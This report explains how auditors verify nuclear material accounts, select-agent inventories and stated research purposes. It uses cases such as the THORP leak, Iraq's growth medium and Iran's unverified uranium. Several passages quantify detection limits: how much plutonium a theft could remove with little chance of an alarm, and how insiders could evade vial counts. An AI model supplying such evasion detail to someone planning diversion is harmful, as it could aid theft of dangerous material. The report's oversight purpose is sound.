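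| Exemption | Who decides | What record survives | What brings the material back under control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material, by use or quantity | The state asks, and the IAEA must agree if the request fits the rule | The exemption itself; under an Additional Protocol, also the amount, use and place in most cases | Processing, or storage with safeguarded material |
| Submarine fuel | The state chooses the use; the IAEA negotiates timing and reporting | Total quantity and composition | Return to a peaceful activity |
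| Schedule 1 chemicals under 100 grams a year | Nobody; it applies automatically | None at international level | Making 100 grams or more in a year, or protective work |
| Weakened strain | The Federal Select Agent Program | The decision and the evidence for it, but no inventory | A change that restores the strain's virulence |
| Small amount of toxin | Nobody; it applies automatically | The supplier's note of the recipient's need | Going over the limit |
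| Patient specimen | Nobody; it applies automatically | The report that identified the agent | Keeping it beyond seven days |

### How a reviewer would test an exemption

Adding up exempt holdings is a sensible start, because amounts that are harmless individually may be dangerous together. The nuclear quantity rule does this well within a country by counting all exempt material against one national limit. Twenty universities therefore cannot each exempt a kilogram of plutonium, although eight states could together exempt a significant quantity. Paragraph 36 sets no total for exemptions by use, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Exemption from IAEA safeguards* applies the quantity limits to those uses too. An older set of nuclear export guidelines, kept online by the Federation of American Scientists, exempts small shipments but adds up all those sent to one country over 12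 months, which makes it harder to split a large order into small ones.

The chemical and toxin rules are weaker here. Ten investigators in one building can each hold the full exempt amount of a toxin. The 100-gram rule applies only to what a laboratory makes in a year, not to what it keeps. A laboratory that made 90 grams of a nerve agent every year and used none would have 900 grams after ten years without having to declare any. That stock would almost certainly break the treaty's purpose rule, but inspectors would have no declaration to compare it with.

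A reviewer should also ask who would notice if the approved use changed. Suppose a company has an exemption for depleted uranium that shields a radiation source. The company closes, and a scrap dealer buys the shield without knowing about the exemption. For a weakened strain, the only people likely to notice a change are the scientists who made it. If an experiment restores the strain's virulence, the law immediately covers it again, but no inventory would show an inspector that the laboratory had it. A reviewer can check for this problem by picking an exempt item, asking to see it in its approved use, and asking what the holder would have had to report if that use had ended a year ago.

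The exemption for patient specimens is the only one in the table with a fixed deadline. The others last until someone crosses a limit, changes the material or remembers to end them. Materials can be forgotten as staff retire and laboratories move, as happened with the smallpox vials in Maryland, and exempt items are easier to forget because nobody asks about them each year. The reviewer should therefore find the oldest exemption on file and ask where the material is now.

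### What to ask before granting one

Abolishing exemptions would probably make oversight worse. A small hospital that had to register before it could handle a plague specimen might stop testing for plague, and public health officials would then hear of an outbreak later than they do now. Auditors would spend much of their time on instruments that contain a gram of uranium. The Board kept a revised version of the small quantities protocol even after calling the protocol a weakness.

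The main argument against exemptions is that a dishonest holder can learn from a published threshold how much it can keep without attracting attention. If record-keeping also stops, an auditor who becomes suspicious ten years later may have nothing to work from, so the objection to waiving records is stronger than the objection to waiving visits. Keeping an entry in a register takes little work, though a central list of toxin holders would need protection from thieves. An authority can often drop the inspections and keep the register entry, as happens under the Additional Protocol for most exempt nuclear material.

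Before granting an exemption, an authority should ask:

1. How much could one holder keep under it, and how much could all holders keep together?
2. What could someone do with that total if the stated purpose were false?
3. Does the limit apply to the stock, or only to what the holder makes or receives in a year?
4. Which checks does the exemption remove, and could a short record of the amount, place and use remain?
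5. What change would end it, and who besides the holder would notice that change?
6. On what date does it lapse if nobody renews it?

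## Reconciling measured material: nuclear accounts

Plant operators keep an account of all nuclear material that is not exempt, much as a shop does a stock-take. They start from the last count, add what has come in, subtract what has gone out, and compare the result with what is on the premises. At a plant that dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates the plutonium, the two figures almost never agree exactly, so the auditor has to judge whether the difference is larger than measurement error could explain.

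### One accounting period, step by step

To set the boundaries of each account, the IAEA first uses a plant's design information to divide the plant into material balance areas. The operator must be able to measure all nuclear material that enters or leaves each area and, when necessary, all the material inside it. According to the IAEA's glossary, the size of an area should depend on how accurately the operator can balance its account. A state can also ask for a separate area around a process step that involves commercial secrets.

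During the period, the operator records every change. Most entries are deliveries and shipments, but the account must also include plutonium that a reactor has produced, material that has decayed, accidental losses and measured waste. Each entry needs a supporting document, such as a weighing record or a laboratory result. If the sender's papers list 100 kilograms for a drum and the receiver measures 95, the 5-kilogram difference is recorded separately in the accounts.

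Waste also needs to be measured separately. An operator could avoid that work by recording as waste any material that went in but did not come out as product. The account would then always balance, even if someone were stealing material from the plant.

At the end of the period, usually a year, the operator takes a physical inventory. Staff empty as much of the equipment as they can and measure the material on hand. Some material stays behind in pipes and filters or as a coating on the walls. The operator estimates this "hold-up" with a model of the equipment, and the estimate is less accurate than an ordinary measurement. Some hold-up comes out only when workers dismantle the plant.

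Inspectors check the inventory while the operator is taking it or soon afterwards. They begin with the figure from their last inspection and use the plant's records to calculate how much material should now be present. They then measure a sample of the containers. Plutonium gives off gamma rays, neutrons and heat, so instruments can check a sealed container without opening it. A laboratory can analyse small samples of the material more precisely. Inspectors may also ask the operator to measure a standard whose true value the agency knows, to test the operator's instruments.

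Without these independent measurements, someone who stole 8 kilograms of plutonium could hide the theft in the account by overstating the final stock by the same amount.

The last step is to close the balance and calculate the material unaccounted for:

MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is the sum of all increases, Y is the sum of all decreases, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. PB plus X minus Y gives the book inventory, the amount that should be there at the end of the period.

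Suppose a plant starts the year with 120 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000 and sends out 975. Its book inventory is 145 kilograms. If the final count is 139 kilograms, the MUF is 6 kilograms. A negative MUF would mean the plant seemed to have gained material.

The final count then becomes the opening figure for the next period. If staff overlook a 6-kilogram container this year and find it next year, this year's MUF will be 6 kilograms too high and next year's will be 6 kilograms too low. Accountants therefore also add up the MUF over several periods. A miscount should cancel out in that total, whereas repeated small thefts would make it grow.

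MUF should be zero in an area that holds only sealed, countable items, such as a store of complete fuel assemblies. Any other figure means something has gone wrong, even if it is only a clerical mistake.

### How large a loss would the account reveal?

Whether 6 kilograms is worrying depends on σMUF (sigma-MUF), the standard deviation of the account's combined measurement error. Suppose the error is 8 kilograms on the year's input, 6 on the output and 1 on each of the two stock counts. If the errors are independent, some will offset others, so the accountant adds their squares and takes the square root, which gives √(64 + 36 + 1 + 1), or about 10 kilograms.

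This invented breakdown fits the 1 per cent error that the IAEA expects at such a plant, if the percentage applies to the 1,000 kilograms that passed through. With a σMUF of 10 kilograms, an honest operator's MUF would fall within 10 kilograms of zero about two-thirds of the time. This σMUF is larger than the significant quantity for plutonium, which is 8 kilograms.

The auditor next chooses an alarm level. A lower level catches more real losses but produces more false alarms. Suppose she accepts a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest accounts. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the alarm level is 1.645 standard deviations, or about 16.4 kilograms. The plant's 6 kilograms is well below that, so she raises no alarm.

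This result is only weak evidence that nothing is missing. If a thief had taken 8 kilograms, a full significant quantity, the MUF would be 8 kilograms on average, and ordinary measurement error could easily reduce it to 6. The alarm would go off only if errors added another 8.4 kilograms, which would happen about 20 per cent of the time. For a 95 per cent chance of an alarm, the loss would have to be 3.29 standard deviations, or about 33 kilograms, which is roughly four significant quantities.

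| Plutonium removed in the year | Chance of an alarm if σMUF is 10 kg | Chance of an alarm if σMUF is 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| 8 kg | 20% | 48% |
| 16 kg | 48% | 94% |
| 25 kg | 80% | More than 99% |
| 33 kg | 95% | More than 99% |

The significant quantity is a planning figure that allows for losses in manufacture, and a bomb can contain less. The Nagasaki bomb held about 6 kilograms of plutonium. In the example, a loss of that size would have only about a 15 per cent chance of being detected through the account.

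Better measurement helps most where the error is largest. Halving the 8-kilogram error on the input would reduce σMUF from 10 kilograms to just over 7, while halving the errors on both stock counts would make almost no difference. To detect a loss of 8 kilograms with 95 per cent confidence, the plant would need a σMUF of about 2.4 kilograms, roughly a quarter of the error the IAEA expects.

The operator could also close the account every month. If the errors on input and output shrink in proportion to the amounts, σMUF falls to about 1.6 kilograms. Most of that comes from the stock counts, which are no more accurate than before. But twelve tests a year give twelve chances of a false alarm, so if the months are independent, the auditor has to set the monthly alarm at about 4.3 kilograms to keep the yearly risk at 5 per cent. A thief who took 8 kilograms in a single month would then set off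 the alarm about 99 per cent of the time.

A thief who took two-thirds of a kilogram each month would also have 8 kilograms after a year, but the monthly tests would have only about a 15 per cent chance of detecting the theft. Adding the twelve monthly figures together recreates the annual account, which has a 20 per cent chance of detecting it. Shorter periods are therefore very good for detecting sudden losses quickly, but do little to reveal slow ones.

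A plant cannot easily stop and empty its tanks every month. Some large plants instead use near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator keeps detailed running figures and makes them available to the IAEA almost at once. If the material inside a piece of equipment cannot be measured, the operator estimates it and states the uncertainty. This allows more frequent balances, but the estimates add errors.

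### The leak at THORP

With a measurement error of 1 per cent, a plant that separates three tonnes of plutonium a year has a σMUF (the standard deviation of material unaccounted for) of about 30 kilograms. British accounts for 2003–04, published in early 2005, showed 29.6 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for at Sellafield, a large nuclear site in north-west England. Officials said that the figure was within international standards for measurement error and that there was no evidence of a real loss.

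At the time, plutonium was leaking at THORP, a Sellafield reprocessing plant covered by another part of the site's accounts. The leak had started after the period covered by the published figures. In April 2005 staff sent a camera into one of the plant's sealed, heavily shielded cells and found a broken pipe. About 83 cubic metres of spent fuel dissolved in nitric acid had run onto the floor. The liquid contained roughly 20 tonnes of uranium and 160 kilograms (20 significant quantities) of plutonium.

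The operator's board of inquiry concluded that the pipe might have begun to fail in July 2004 and had broken completely by mid-January 2005. The pipe fed a tank that hung from rods so that staff could weigh its contents for the accounts, and the tank's movement had worn the metal out. Samples and level readings from the cell had given earlier signs of a leak, but staff missed them, partly because they didn't expect a modern plant to leak. They looked inside the cell only after the plant's material accountants reported a large discrepancy.

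The accounts did reveal a loss that the plant's operators had overlooked, but it involved far more plutonium than a bomb-maker would need and may have gone unnoticed for nine months. All the liquid stayed inside the cell and the operator later recovered it, but a thief could have used those months to take the plutonium elsewhere.

### Seals and cameras between counts

Inspectors can't measure everything every day, so they use seals and cameras to preserve what they learned at the last count. If an inspector measures a container, seals it and finds the seal intact a year later, she can usually rely on the old measurement. Inspectors call this unbroken record continuity of knowledge.

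A simple seal is a loop of wire closed by a metal cap with unique marks, which inspectors record when they attach it. A cut wire or the wrong marks will show that someone has opened the container, though the seal won't keep anyone out. Electronic seals can also record when the container was opened. Cameras in tamper-evident housings photograph a store at intervals, and inspectors later check the pictures for movements the operator has not declared.

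Seals save inspectors a lot of work at reactors. Some reactors now run for 18 months between refuellings, so the core may be closed when the annual inspection is due. The inspectors then rely on the seal they placed on the core at the last check, and examine the fuel when the operator next opens the core.

If a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors have to measure the material again. This takes far more work in a large plant than in a small store, and they can't do it at all without access to the site.

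The IAEA lost continuity of knowledge twice at Al Qa'qaa, a weapons complex south of Baghdad. It had sealed Iraq's stock of HMX there because this powerful conventional explosive can also compress the core of a nuclear bomb. Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned almost four years later. Iraq then said it had moved 32 of the original 228 tonnes to make explosives for quarrying, mostly at cement works. This was plausible because HMX has industrial uses, but inspectors could not check the claim by weighing explosives that had already been detonated.

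The inspectors sealed the remaining HMX again and last checked seals at the site in March 2003, shortly before the American-led invasion forced them to leave. In October 2004 Iraq's interim government told the agency that about 342 tonnes of high explosives had disappeared from the complex, including nearly 195 tonnes of HMX. The government blamed looting after the fall of Baghdad on 9 April 2003. Some American officials suggested that Saddam Hussein's forces might have moved the explosives before US troops arrived. But a television crew had filmed American soldiers opening bunkers at the site on 18 April, and the film appeared to show explosives and an IAEA seal, so looting more likely explains at least part of the loss.

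The seals could not settle the matter because no inspector had returned to check them, and after 19 months there were no explosives left behind them to count. Even intact seals would not have proved that the explosives were still inside. Inspectors had noted in January 2003 that someone could remove the slats from the bunkers' ventilation openings and take explosives out without touching the seals on the doors.

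### Iran's enriched uranium since June 2025

The IAEA's largest current loss of continuity is in Iran. Its inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it.

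At 60 per cent enrichment, 440.9 kilograms of uranium contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities of 25 kilograms each. Grossi, the agency's director general, said that Iran could build as many as ten bombs from this uranium if it chose to, but that this did not mean Iran had a weapon (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. watchdog hasn’t been able to verify Iran’s stockpile*, 2025). The 8 unverified kilograms contained less than 5 kilograms of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity.

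Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. The IAEA stopped its inspections immediately and decided by the end of the month to withdraw its staff. After such an event, Iran's safeguards agreement requires a special report on the location and condition of its nuclear material. Iran agreed in September 2025 to provide this report, but ended the September agreement in November. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again.

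The agency can no longer close the account for the bombed sites. It has an opening figure, PB, but no record of what has come in or gone out since then and no final count, so it cannot calculate MUF. The 440.9 kilograms is therefore the last known balance, not "material unaccounted for" in the technical sense. The same is true of 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium.

Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed a significant amount of the most enriched material was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). But in February the agency had told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance. The images didn't show what the vehicles were carrying, so the agency asked to go in and check. Iran replied that the complex had come under illegal military attack.

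Iran may also have changed the stock by enriching more uranium. On 12 June 2025 it declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit the next day. The bombing prevented that visit, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The agency has also had no access since February 2021 to the workshops where Iran makes and tests centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It therefore cannot set a reliable upper limit on how much enrichment Iran could have done at places inspectors have not seen.

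Iran says talks on restarting inspections cannot resume while the US president threatens further attacks on its nuclear facilities, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). The concern has some force, because an accurate list of where the uranium is stored would also help an attacker choose targets. The UN agency accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but maintains that Iran cannot suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?* reported that by June 2026 the agency was describing verification of the uranium as "long overdue" by its normal standards.

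In its latest report, circulated on 13 November 2026, the IAEA says it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, which is different from finding that Iran has diverted any. Inspectors visited the undamaged Bushehr power plant in June and September 2026, but those visits could not establish anything about uranium stored elsewhere. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran on 19 November to let inspectors into the bombed sites.

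If inspectors return, they will have to find the containers, weigh them and measure the enrichment of the uranium inside. Bombing may have crushed or buried some containers, in which case inspectors will have to estimate part of the stock, much as an operator estimates hold-up in a pipe. If their total is then 25 kilograms too low, the missing uranium could be under the rubble or someone could have driven it away, and the agency would have no seal or camera records from those months to help it determine which.

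## Reconciling counted items: vials and freezers

A count of vials has no measurement error, so a laboratory can keep a simpler account than a plutonium plant. In the US, for example, section 17 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* lists the records that a registered laboratory must keep, and section 11(e) sets out when it must check its stock against them. The government last amended both sections in January 2017, and that text was still in force in August 2026.

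### What the records must contain

Section 17 requires an accurate, current inventory for each select agent in long-term storage. The table shows the inventory's main entries, with invented details for a laboratory that works on plague.

| Required entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Name and characteristics | Plague bacteria, with the strain name and the reference number of its genome sequence |
| Quantity acquired, date and source | 10 vials on 4 March 2025, from another registered laboratory |
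| Location | Building 2, room 114, freezer B |
| Removal and return | One vial out and back on 9 June 2025, with the name of the person each time |
| Agent used and purpose of use | The same strain, to test a new antibiotic |
| Final disposition | Two vials used up in experiments |
| Transfers within the laboratory | Three vials to a colleague on 1 July 2025, with both names |

An auditor can work out the book inventory from these entries. The laboratory received ten vials, used up two and passed three to a colleague, so freezer B should contain five.

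The account must also include vials the laboratory fills itself. Section 17 requires only the quantity acquired from someone else, but under Federal Select Agent Program guidance, every sample in long-term storage should have a written record. Related samples can share a record. In the guidance's example, 14 vials of infected mouse lung from one experiment have a single reference number. The record must give the total, and staff must note each vial they remove.

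The laboratory must also log everyone who enters an area containing select agents, and explain any discrepancy in writing. It must keep its records for three years after the material's final disposition.

The purpose-of-use entry is the most relevant to whether the laboratory uses its stock as declared. But a Federal Select Agent Program inspection checklist lists each requirement as a question to be answered yes, no or not applicable, so a laboratory could presumably get a "yes" for recording a purpose, even a vague or false one.

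CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), a January 2024 proposal, would make the entry more useful by having the laboratory record the date, person and purpose together each time someone took an agent out of storage. An auditor could then compare the reason given for each removal with that day's experiments. CDC's final rule in December 2024 changed only the list of agents and left the other proposals for separate action. CDC's next step, in September 2026, was to invite comments on a new form for reporting the discovery of unregistered agents, according to Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026).

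### Long-term storage, working stock and toxins

The inventory covers an agent only while it is in long-term storage, meaning a system designed to keep it viable for future use, such as a freezer. The programme generally counts material as stored if it is not part of an ongoing experiment, or if nobody has touched it for a significant time, such as 30 days. Staff don't have to inventory working stock, which is material in current use, but they must keep it in a registered location, and only people who have passed a government security check may access it.

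One vial can give rise to both working stock and material for long-term storage. Suppose a scientist takes a vial of concentrated bacteria from the freezer, uses a little to start several tubes of culture and puts the vial back. The vial is still in long-term storage, while the tubes are working stock. If she later freezes a sample from the experiment for future analysis, that sample belongs in long-term storage and needs a record.

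The distinction saves a lot of paperwork, since staff destroy many cultures within days. But it leaves material that is multiplying out of the inventory. And because the 30 days is an example rather than a limit, a laboratory could keep a tube out of the inventory by calling it working stock. The programme expects laboratories to be able to explain how and why they classify material this way, so an inspector can ask which experiment a tube belongs to and whether that experiment is still running.

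The rules make no such distinction for toxins. A registered laboratory must list all the toxin it holds, with the initial and current quantities, and record the amount, date, user and purpose of each use. The programme also expects staff to update a vial's recorded quantity every time they use it.

Such an account is possible because a toxin is a chemical and cannot multiply. If a vial held 100 milligrams of ricin at the start of the year and the log shows ten uses of 4 milligrams each, 60 milligrams should remain. An auditor can measure the contents and compare the result with that figure, much as she would with plutonium. Botulinum toxin is harder to account for because the bacteria that produce it can make more. The rules also list those bacteria as select agents.

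### When a laboratory has to count

Section 11(e) requires a complete audit of the affected agents and toxins in long-term storage when a collection is relocated, a principal investigator arrives or leaves, or a theft or loss occurs. After a theft or loss, the audit must cover everything under the responsible scientist's control.

The official advice is looser than the rule. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Plan Guidance* describes an audit as an examination of "a portion" of the inventory, large enough to verify that the controls are effective. It leaves the depth of the audit to the laboratory. A table of suggested audits from the Federal Select Agent Program, last reviewed in August 2020, includes these:

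| Event | Suggested audit |
|---|---|
| Theft or loss | Every sample in the scientist's collection and any other stock in the same freezer, starting within 48 hours |
| Principal investigator joins or leaves | Every sample in the collection; all sealed containers for tampering |
| Planned move to another building or campus | Every sample handled since the last inventory; all sealed containers for tampering |
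| Other move to a different registered area | 10% of the unsealed stock; all sealed containers for tampering |
| Laboratory worker leaves | 10% of the samples that the person worked with; all sealed containers for tampering |
| Emergency move within the same area | None, unless there is evidence of theft or loss |

A laboratory that checked 10 per cent of its unsealed vials after a move would be following the guidance, but the check would be hard to describe as a complete audit.

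Section 11(e) does not require audits at set intervals, so a collection that stays in one place under the same scientist for 15 years, with no reported loss, does not have to be counted under that section. The laboratory must inspect each registered room every year, but the rules do not specify that this inspection include a full count. The laboratory must also audit after a theft, but somebody has to notice the theft first, and in a large collection that might itself take a count.

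Laboratories can reduce the work of counting by sealing boxes of samples they rarely use. Staff count the vials, close the box with tamper-evident tape and check only the tape in later audits. Nuclear inspectors use seals in the same way, but they attach their own. Here the laboratory seals its own boxes, so an insider with access to the tape might be able to open a box and reseal it.

The Federal Select Agent Program may require a laboratory to open any or all of its sealed boxes for a vial-by-vial count, even if the seals are intact. Inspectors can ask for this at any inspection, whether or not one of the events in section 11(e) has occurred, and they can arrive without notice.

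### How many vials to check

A full count of 5,000 vials is slow work, so an auditor may prefer to pick entries at random from the inventory and look for those vials. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with large stores of containers, and a formula they use works for vials too:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

N is the number of vials on the inventory, and d is the number of missing vials the auditor wants to be able to detect. β (beta) is the risk she will accept that her sample includes none of the d missing vials and she overlooks the problem. The result, n, is the number of vials she has to look for.

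The formula comes from the chance that her sample includes none of the missing vials. If she looks for n of the N vials, each missing vial has a chance of 1 − n/N of falling outside her sample. The chance that all d fall outside it is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. When d is more than one, the approximation makes n slightly larger than necessary, so it errs on the side of caution.

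Suppose the inventory lists 5,000 vials and the auditor accepts a 5 per cent risk of failing to detect that any are missing. If 25 are missing, she needs to check about 565 entries. If only one is missing, she needs to check 4,750.

| Vials missing from 5,000 | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Chance that a 10% sample finds a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,750 | 10% |
| 5 | 2,254 | 41% |
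| 25 | 565 | 93% |
| 100 | 148 | More than 99% |

A 10 per cent sample is a good way to check whether a laboratory keeps its records properly, since a badly run collection will have many gaps, but it is a very poor way to detect theft, because a thief needs only one vial.

With plutonium, an auditor can often set d higher. If a store held 5,000 containers with one kilogram in each, a thief would need eight of them for a significant quantity, so the auditor could set d to eight and check about 1,560 containers. If someone can grow a pathogen, no number of missing vials is small enough to ignore. After a suspected theft, only a full count is sufficient, and the programme recommends one.

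The calculation also assumes that the auditor chooses at random and that nobody can predict her choice. The programme suggests that a laboratory with a large inventory might concentrate on checking the samples it handled most recently. This is sensible for finding clerical errors, which usually happen when someone moves a vial, but a thief who knew about it would take a vial that had not been handled recently. However many entries the auditor checks, she can only detect missing vials, because unlisted vials have no entries.

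### Why a correct count is weak evidence of proper use

Even if the auditor finds all 5,000 vials, she can't tell how much material the laboratory has grown from them. Unlike the plutonium output of a reactor, the growth of bacteria or viruses is hard to calculate afterwards, because it depends on the conditions and on when someone stops it. If a worker grew extra bacteria and took them out of the building, the account would still balance, because the unrecorded growth and removal would cancel out.

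More precise measurement would not solve this. Laboratories normally destroy most of what they grow, so even an auditor who knew exactly how much a culture had produced would have to trust the record of how much staff had destroyed. Some organisms also die in storage, so a vial can be present and correctly labelled but contain nothing that will grow.

### Is counting worth the effort?

The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) concluded that the government should not require laboratories to count vials, except when an agent travels between sites. The committee considered such counts unreliable and counter-productive because organisms replicate, and warned of "a false sense of security". It wanted laboratories to record which agents they held, where they kept them and who had access, and to rely on controlling that access. This approach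 also covers working stock, which the inventory leaves out.

Counting also takes time that inspectors could spend elsewhere. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that inspectors from the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security repeated much of the work of CDC and APHIS inspectors, including inventory checks, and it saw no value in the duplication. In another review, GAO reported that some experts and laboratory representatives were concerned that the select agent programme might not be targeting the riskiest activities, partly because it had not formally assessed which activities those were. According to Gizmodo, GAO also found that inspections focused too much on things like preventing theft and too little on preventing accidents. That criticism covers locks and guards as well as vial counts, so it only partly supports the committee's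 case.

Regulators justify counting more as a way to hold laboratories responsible for their materials than as a way to check how the materials are used. A laboratory must report a theft or loss as soon as it discovers one. In its 2024 proposal, CDC defined a loss as the inability to account for an agent known to be in the holder's possession. A laboratory that never recorded how many vials it had could lose one without knowing. An inventory also helps when a scientist leaves, because her successor can use it to identify the tubes in the freezer.

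Other federal bodies have taken a similar view. GAO named inventory control as one of six key elements of managing biological agents in high-containment laboratories, along with training and incident reporting. The Federal Experts Security Advisory Panel's *Guidance on the Inventory of Biological Material* (2024) also recommends inventories for biological material outside the select agent rules, partly to prevent "orphaned" samples that nobody is responsible for. It describes the inventory process for those collections as "qualitative", which is closer to the register the 2009 committee wanted than to a vial-by-vial count.

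The committee was right that a count is poor evidence of how a laboratory uses a pathogen, but counting is still the laboratory's simplest way to notice a missing container. A skilled insider would probably leave the vial in place and take a little of its contents, which a count would miss. But a count can catch the loss of a whole vial, whether a hurried thief took it or staff misplaced it when packing a freezer badly. People outside the Federal Select Agent Program cannot easily tell how often counts catch such losses. The program's summary of its 2025 inspection reports covers how quickly it issued them but gives no figures for inventory errors.

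Full counts are easiest to justify when a scientist hands over a collection or someone suspects a theft, because one missing vial matters then and checking only a sample of the vials would probably not reveal it. At an ordinary inspection, an hour is probably better spent on the entry logs, laboratory notebooks and approved protocols than on recounting a sealed archive. Inspectors can already demand all of these records, which contain at least some evidence of what staff did with a vial between taking it out and putting it back.

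## Checking that use matches the stated purpose

To learn what staff did with a vial while it was out of the freezer, an auditor has to rely on the traces the work left. Someone in the laboratory could forge almost any one of these, so she compares several that different people made for different reasons, since a false account would have to agree with all of them.

### Records made for different reasons

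The hypothetical laboratory holds 40 vials of anthrax bacteria and has declared that it tests an antibody treatment once a month. The auditor picks a month, such as March 2027, and asks for everything that month's test should have left behind.

| Evidence | Who produces it, and why | What it should show for March |
|---|---|---|
| Approved project plan | A safety committee, to control risk before work starts | One test, with its method and the amount of culture |
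| Withdrawal log | The scientist, to keep the inventory up to date | One vial removed, with a date and a purpose |
| Laboratory notebook | The scientist, so that others can repeat the test | The steps, times and readings |
| Door records | The security office, to keep strangers out | Two of the six named staff in the room that day |
| Video | The security office, to investigate breaches | Two people carrying out the steps in the notebook |
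| Purchases | The finance office, to pay suppliers | Enough growth medium for one test |
| Steriliser log | Maintenance staff, to prove that waste is safe | One load of waste, soon after the test |
| Test result | The treatment's developer, for its application to a regulator | One new measurement of the treatment's strength |

Suppose the log and the notebook both show one test, on 9 March, but the door records show the same two scientists in the room on 9, 16 and 23 March, and the steriliser ran three loads of waste. The scientists may have repeated a failed test, cleaned out a cupboard, or grown bacteria that they did not record. The auditor can ask each of them separately what happened on 16 March, then check whether the purchases fit their answers. Interviews work better after she has read the records, because people who have rehearsed a general account of a project probably haven't rehearsed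 what they did on a particular day.

Evidence from staffing takes longer to appear but is hard to disguise. A project that only tests whether a treatment keeps its strength has no obvious need for an aerosol engineer.

The value of an extra record depends on who keeps it. Suppose someone giving a false account has a 30 per cent chance of making a mistake in any one record. If the mistakes in five records are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. But if one scientist writes all five, she can copy the same story into each, and the chance may be little more than 30 per cent. An auditor with limited time should therefore ask for a record the scientist doesn't write, such as the steriliser log, before asking for a second notebook by her.

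Many laboratories also have a two-person rule that forbids anyone from doing certain steps alone. A thief then needs an accomplice, and the auditor gets a second witness. The rule is weaker if the same two friends always work together, and it doesn't help if their director ordered the misuse.

The hardest misuse to detect takes place inside an approved session. Two authorised scientists could take out the right vial on the right day, run the declared test, and then use what is left in the tube for an undeclared experiment. The log, the door records and the waste would all match the declared test. A ceiling camera might show an extra step, but it could not show what was in the tube.

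If the holder itself is the suspect, everyone who keeps its internal records works for it. The most useful evidence is then in records held by outsiders, such as suppliers' invoices, customs papers and results sent to a foreign regulator.

### Growth medium in Iraq

UN inspectors used suppliers' files in this way in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up any biological weapons and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check. Iraq said it had no such weapons and admitted only to some military research. In 1991 inspectors visited Al Hakam, a plant in the desert south-west of Baghdad that Iraq said was for making animal feed. Its fermenters, which are tanks for growing microbes, could have been used for that, so the visit did not settle what the plant was for.

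By early 1995 the inspectors had evidence from foreign suppliers that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, most of it in 1988. Growth medium is the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq replied that the medium was for hospitals, which use it to identify patients' infections. But Iraq's hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year, so 39 tonnes would have lasted them almost two centuries, and the medium keeps for only a few years.

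The packaging didn't fit Iraq's claim that the medium was for hospitals either. Hospitals buy medium in packs of a kilogram or less because it spoils once opened, but Iraq had bought it in drums of 25 kilograms or more. The inspectors also could not find about 17 tonnes of the medium. Iraq said it had sent medium to regional hospitals, where rioters destroyed it in 1991.

In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council there was a high risk that Iraq had used the missing medium to make biological weapons. On 1 July Iraq admitted producing anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin in bulk, but denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam, Iraq's main production plant,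 in 1996.

The comparison worked partly because Iraq had given a specific purpose. Hospital diagnosis implies a certain amount of medium and a certain kind of packaging, and inspectors could check both. If Iraq had said the medium was for a new biotechnology industry, inspectors would have found it much harder to call 39 tonnes absurd. The comparison also worked because Iraq could not alter the invoices held by its suppliers.

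The missing medium was much weaker evidence of what Iraq still had. Inspectors later calculated how much more anthrax Iraq could have grown than it had declared, and in January 2003 President George W. Bush cited one such estimate, 25,000 litres, in making his case against Iraq. Many people mistook this estimate of what Iraq could have made for an estimate of what it had. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no stocks of biological weapons and judged that Iraq had probably destroyed them in 1991 and 1992.

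### How a smallpox project gets approved

Under rules that WHO revised in 2016, scientists need its permission for any research with live smallpox virus, so outsiders see the plan before the work starts. Scientists can do the work only in the maximum-containment laboratory at CDC or VECTOR. They may not genetically alter the virus or make live virus from its DNA. No laboratory other than these two may hold more than 20 per cent of the virus's genome.

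In its yearly review of these projects, WHO's advisory committee looked at ten ongoing proposals in 2018 and twelve new and continuing ones in October 2023, according to a report by WHO's director-general.

A proposal from CDC must include convincing results with related viruses and a reason the work now needs live smallpox virus, according to slides by Hutson, who heads CDC's poxvirus branch. A request from the FDA, the US drug regulator, can be such a reason. CDC had eight approved projects at the time: two on diagnostic tests, two on vaccines, three on treatments and one on a mouse model of the disease.

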